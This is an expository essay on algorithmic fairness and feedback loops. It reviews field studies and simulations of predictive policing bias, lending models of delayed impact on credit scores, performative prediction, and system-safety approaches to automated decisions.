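There are two reasons not to rely on this. Ensign and colleagues found that their simulated PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes. Residents also don't report crime equally everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual level of crime.

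### Evidence from police departments

There is much less evidence from real deployments. The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigates technology, says there have been few independent reviews because the companies have not released their raw data. It adds that even the Oakland study did not involve actual predictions.

The best-known field evidence comes from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests during a randomized trial of an algorithm that Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. The boxes were chosen by either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random each day, and the officers did not know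 which had chosen them.

Across the three divisions, the ethnic composition of arrests was almost the same on the analysts' days and the algorithm's. Among the Black, Latino and white people arrested, 41% were Black on both sets of days, while 45% were Latino on the analysts' days and 46% on the algorithm's. Inside the boxes, the Black share was 49% on the analysts' days and 56% on the algorithm's. This difference was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 500 arrests in the boxes, the trial could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The boxes had roughly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days.

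| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst | Arrests in boxes: algorithm | Arrests per reported crime: analyst | Arrests per reported crime: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per crime did not rise significantly in any division. That is plausible, but if the crime count includes offences that officers discovered on patrol, measuring arrests per crime would hide some of the effect that critics fear.

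The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had biases of their own. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether arrests in general were biased, only that the algorithm did not change their ethnic composition. The trial could not show much about a feedback loop either. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. No division took part for longer than 239 days. The algorithm also used reports of burglary and car theft, which come mostly from victims, whereas the urn model's worst results depend on crimes that only the police discover. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that leave officers more discretion.

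In a Pittsburgh trial, described in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) chose to predict homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault because police presence has less effect on whether these crimes are recorded. For a year, the city sent extra patrols to predicted hot spots in one half of each police zone and switched halves every week. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the hot spots with extra patrols. During more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each, officers made only four arrests. This shows that patrols need not produce many new records, but officers were told to talk to residents and avoid heavy enforcement, so it doesn't show what happens where they patrol more aggressively.

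*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) is the most informative study on feedback. It estimates how instructing police to go to a box changes what happens there. Jabri studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the department added two kinds of burglary to the crimes it used for predictions, and officers began to receive a new set of boxes. The software kept calculating the old set in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones they would have received without the change.

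Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 per 1,000, which is more than the average for such boxes. Traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000, though that estimate was only marginally significant. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. Patrols that prevent burglaries reduce the number on record, which should lower the forecast for that box. Gunshot calls, which were among the inputs to this city's predictions, should raise it. Traffic incidents were not among the inputs, but a department that added them would risk creating the kind of loop that Ensign and colleagues describe.

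Jabri also found racial differences that the Los Angeles trial did not. In the boxes and the areas immediately around them, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell by 68% relative to what she estimates would have happened without the patrols. Arrests of Black people rose by 24%. That increase was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two groups was (p = 0.019). Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted towards Black people relative to white people (p = 0.047). The two studies are compatible because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri compared boxes that police were told to patrol with boxes that they were not. However, Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, and her results come from one place. She measured separate links in the feedback loop but did not test whether later predictions became more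 distorted.

Simulation can follow the whole loop, but it requires assumptions about each step. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting with real crime records from 2019. They ran each of eight settings 20 times, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. They compared PredPol with hot spot policing, an older method that maps where recent crimes were densest. On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the version of hot spot policing that used a month of records.

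Racial bias did not grow steadily, whereas in the urn it does. The gap sometimes narrowed temporarily when new reports drew police from neighbourhoods with one racial majority towards those with the other. Semsar and colleagues expect it to widen again once patrols concentrate in the new area, but say longer simulations are needed to confirm this. The direction of the bias also depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol tended to shift police towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings.

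The Baltimore simulation treats police records as if they included every crime, applies the same reporting rate everywhere and assumes that patrols deter no one. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Since Jabri found that patrols cut serious crime by about 30%, both models probably exaggerate the feedback loop for burglary and robbery. They probably exaggerate it less for drug possession, which police record mainly when they go looking for it. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would use the software for several years in some districts but not in comparable ones, and measure crime by surveying residents instead of counting police records.

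## Fairness over time: what a model of the dynamics shows

Dobbe, Dean, Gilbert and Kohli conclude from these feedback loops that a snapshot of one round of decisions and outcomes can't establish whether a bank's policy is fair if the bank's decisions change its borrowers' lives. Such a snapshot, like the lending table with its equal error rates, could mislead by hiding what caused the figures or by leaving out what happens next.

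### Two causes behind the same data

The evidence about causes is a mathematical proof in Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They examined observational tests of fairness, which use only the joint distribution of people's groups, scores and outcomes. They constructed two imaginary populations, each with two equal-sized groups, coded a = +1 and a = −1. In both populations, a lender wants to predict who will repay.

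In one population, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second repay their loans. The lender sees a financial record, X, which averages +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't, with the same random scatter in both groups. The most accurate score is R = X + a, where a is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, so a lender who uses it is profiling people by group. Two people with identical records of 0.5 get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment chances of 95% and 27%.

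In the other population, repayment depends only on income, and the groups have different incomes. The most accurate score is income, so people with the same income get the same score.

An observational test can't distinguish these populations. In the profiling case, the logarithm of the odds of repayment is 2a from the group plus 2X from the record, or 2R in total. Once the lender knows R, the group adds no information, as in the income case. Hardt and his co-authors then choose the incomes so that their distribution in each group matches that of R. Every count an auditor could make is now the same in both cases, so if one lender fails a test, the other must fail it too. But to equalize the error rates, the profiling lender has to ignore group membership, whereas the other lender has to start using it, by marking down applicants from the richer group.

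This is a strong argument for a causal model, but the model doesn't have to be dynamic. Neither population changes over time, and an auditor could tell them apart by finding out whether the lender's extra information was income or ancestry.

### What a loan does to the borrower

The case for dynamics rests on what happens after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, followed borrowers through one round of lending. (Sarah Dean also co-wrote the position paper.) Let π(x) be the share of a group with credit score x, τ(x) the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) the average change in score that a loan brings. The change in the group's mean score is then

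Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

summed over all scores. A policy does active harm if Δμ is negative. It does relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would be if the bank simply maximized its profit, which can happen even while scores are rising.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. In an invented group of 100 people, 10 have a 0.9 chance of repaying, 20 have a 0.7 chance and 50 have a 0.6 chance. The other 20 never get a loan.

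| People who get loans | Repay | Default | Change in group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 with a 0.9 chance | 9 | 1 | +5.25 |
| Also the 20 with a 0.7 chance | 23 | 7 | +6.75 |
| Also the 50 with a 0.6 chance | 53 | 27 | −0.75 |

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance above 80%, so it would maximize profit by lending to 10 people. Lending to 30 would be better for the group. Each loan beyond that lowers the group's mean score by 0.15 points, so relative harm begins after 40 loans and active harm after 75.

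Now suppose that the bank would lend to 80% of a second, much larger group, and that a regulator requires equal selection rates. Most of the bank's profit comes from the larger group, so it will keep the common rate near 80%, and the smaller group's mean score will fall. If a default removed only 75 points, the same 80 loans would raise the smaller group's mean by 19.5 points. A snapshot would show perfect parity in both cases, but it wouldn't show whether the policy hurts the group, because that depends on how many points a default removes.

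Liu and colleagues proved that maximizing profit never does active harm if a default is worse for the bank than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. In that case, the bank demands a higher chance of repayment than the borrower needs to benefit on average. They also proved that requiring equal selection rates can improve a group's scores or do active harm, depending on the sizes of the groups and the distribution of scores, and that the same holds for equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay.

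Which criterion is safer depends on the population. In some populations equal selection rates do active harm while equal opportunity raises scores, and in others the reverse happens. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit. If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends that group too little, and both criteria help in a wider range of cases.

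They also ran a simulation with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the actual repayment rates of Black and white people at each score. They assumed that repaying a loan raised a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered the mean score of Black people, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion lowered their mean score.

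The model assumes that a refusal leaves a score unchanged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected application can lower a score, but say the effect is small compared with a default, and they explain how to add it to the formula. The results of the invented example depend on this assumption. A loan to someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying lowers that person's score by 15 points on average, so the loan would be better than a refusal that lowered it by more. If a refusal lowered a score by 50 points, lending to 10, 30 or 80 people would change the mean score by −39.75, −28.25 or −10.75 points, respectively. Lending to 80 people, which did active harm in the table, would then be the least harmful of the three policies. A credit score also doesn't reflect the car or training course that a refused applicant couldn't pay for.

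### When a fairer policy helps both sides

A fairness requirement can therefore backfire, but in the same kind of model it can also succeed. In November 2026, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo asked in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* when a fairer policy would also be better for the bank once borrowers return for another loan. In their model, a bank gives some weight to fairness and the rest to its own losses. It uses existing data to choose the best policy for that weighting, then applies the policy again to the population that its first decisions have changed.

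The bank can gain by lending to borrowers at its break-even point, because repayment can make their next loan profitable. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It then breaks even when the chance of repayment is 5/6, or about 83%, so a loan at that point earns nothing on average. But if the borrower repays and their chance rises to, say, 90%, the next loan is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore brings an expected future profit of 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33 units. The bank would miss this profit if it refused the first loan, since in the model a refused applicant's score never improves. A bank that looked only at existing data would refuse applicants just below the break-even point, but a modest weight on fairness would lead it to lend to them.

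The general theorem depends on what the bank means by fairness. Under a Rawlsian aim, named after the philosopher John Rawls, the bank tries to help the worse-off group, and this never reduces lending to anyone. If lending to disadvantaged borrowers at the break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would, then any small weight on fairness can be replaced by a larger one that is better for at least one side and worse for neither. Under an egalitarian aim, the bank tries to narrow the gap between groups, possibly by refusing more people in the better-off group. The result then holds only if the bank gains more on one group than it loses on the other and the disadvantaged group doesn't end up ahead.

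Simulations with the same 2003 credit data, this time with a 50-point penalty for refusal, show the difference. Under the Rawlsian aim, the bank lost less with a small weight on fairness than with none. Raising the weight until no further increase would reduce the bank's losses lowered the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged. Under the egalitarian aim, the bank did best by ignoring fairness, because pursuing it meant losing too much by turning away white applicants.

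Here, "better for borrowers" refers only to how often the bank refuses people in each group, which is what Valdrighi and colleagues measure. If repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Lending therefore most clearly benefits both the bank and the borrower when that chance is between two thirds and 83%, a range that includes the 20 people with a 0.7 chance in the invented example.

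The result is also misleading if the bank measures its success by accuracy instead of profit. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, their ability to repay fell. This made the bank's decisions more accurate, because people who had defaulted were easier to refuse correctly the next time.

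### Removing the conflict between criteria

Dynamics also matter for the theorem that equal error rates and equally reliable predictions can't both hold when base rates differ. In a static problem, the decision maker takes the base rates as given. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, consider an employer whose hiring policy affects which skills people acquire. If the policy eventually makes both groups equally productive, the base rates are equal and the conflict disappears.

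Whether one policy can achieve this depends on how much freedom the employer has. Suppose the employer has a single test score and can choose only a cutoff for each group, and one group starts with lower skills or finds training more expensive. To make the groups equally productive, the employer must give that group a stronger incentive to train, which requires a different cutoff. But Somerstep and his co-authors prove that equal error rates require the same cutoff for both groups, so the employer can't achieve both.

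When the employer considers many skills, it can change people's incentives to train by changing the weight on skills they can improve. It can adjust error rates without affecting those incentives by changing the weight on skills they can't improve. The proof shows that, given enough skills of both kinds, many policies satisfy all the criteria at once.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which already allowed for equal base rates. The new result also concerns the long run, after a workforce has gradually turned over, and does not account for unfairness before then. The policies it describes can weight the same skill differently for different groups. Liu and colleagues note that group-specific cutoffs in lending may face legal challenges, and group-specific weights in hiring would probably face similar ones.

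### Whether feedback always makes bias worse

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* mostly presents feedback as a danger. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) adopts its dynamical approach but reaches a more mixed conclusion. It distinguishes five types of feedback loop by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
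|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands their accent |
| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | The data for retraining | A bank learns about repayment only from people to whom it lends |

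The urn model of policing is a model loop. Several types of loop can operate at once and can be hard to tell apart. For example, a student who prepares for an entrance exam may become better qualified (an individual loop) or may only get a higher mark (a feature loop).

Engineers also distinguish between the direction of feedback and the stability of the system. Positive feedback amplifies a change and negative feedback dampens it. A stable system settles at a predictable point, which may not be desirable. Positive feedback often causes instability, but not always, because something else may limit the growth.

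Pagan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated platform that decides whether to recommend a video to each of 1,000 users. To simulate a sampling loop, they assume that users who don't get the recommendation leave and that newcomers tend to come from whichever group is already larger. The group that is less interested in the video shrinks from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps, and the system then remains stable at that level.

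In the simulation of a feature loop, the groups are equally interested, but the platform's records initially understate one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round adds information about what people click on, and because this information is accurate for everyone, the error is gone after 50,000 steps. In the model loop, the platform learns only from users who got the recommendation, so its predictions quickly become accurate for the more interested group and improve much more slowly for the other. In the outcome loop, recommendations make clicks more or less likely, and the platform's estimates of both groups' real interest settle at the wrong values. These simulations show that feedback can reduce bias, but not how often it does so on real platforms.

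A system can even settle at a prediction that is both accurate and harmful. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models that change the data they predict, known since 2020 as performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the data it produces.

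For example, suppose that a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and that their default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. If it predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The process settles at 20%, where the predicted and actual rates match. Yet if the bank had predicted no defaults, only 10% would have defaulted. The average squared error for a prediction q is 0.1 + 0.3q, so the stable prediction has an error of 0.16, while the inaccurate prediction of zero has an error of 0.10. An auditor who only compared predicted and actual default rates would approve the 20% prediction, although it caused half of the defaults.

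Dean continued this line of work with De Pasquale and Frasca in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), which proposes that platforms pursue fairness over a period of time instead of enforcing it at every step. They argue that this need not be a simple trade-off against a platform's performance, because a more balanced platform may keep more of its users and creators. Their simulation of political content supports this only in part, because mixing in random material kept users' opinions from drifting to the extremes but also reduced engagement. They expect a better compromise from recommending items that offer a new viewpoint and still match a user's other interests.

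### The missing measurements

All these models require information about how people respond to decisions. The 2003 credit data contain repayment rates at each score, but the changes of +75, −150 and −50 points are assumptions. So are the training costs in the hiring model and the behaviour of users on the simulated platform. Somerstep and colleagues say that an employer would need a correct model of how each worker weighs the costs and benefits of training. This is demanding because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an institution can check whether a model is stable from the data it produces, but to find the optimal model the institution has to know what every alternative would have produced.

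These dynamics can be measured in principle, and Jabri's study of police patrols estimated some links of a real feedback loop. A bank could learn more by lending at random to people it would normally refuse, but some of them would default and be worse off. The same experiment with bail would mean deciding at random who stays in jail. Without such evidence, a dynamic model can still show that a conclusion depends on a particular assumption, such as that refusing an applicant does no harm, but it is a weak basis for choosing a precise cutoff.

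Dobbe's later work relies less on such forecasts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in systems controlled partly by software. Its practitioners identify the harms they want to prevent, then constrain the software, people and institutions together, because changing the model alone can't make the whole system safe. For example, without knowing whether a default lowers a borrower's score by 75 points or 150, a lender could limit how fast it expands lending before the results of earlier loans are known, let refused applicants appeal, and give a named person the power to suspend the model.

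In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe applied the same view to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. He objected that the report frames safety mainly in technical terms and adds social and institutional measures afterwards, when they should be part of the design from the start. He acknowledged, however, that the experts had recognized a need for system safety.

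A bank can't use the approach to work out how many loans would help a group most. Constraining harm also requires data on what happens to people after the decision, including applicants the bank refused, who no longer appear in its records.
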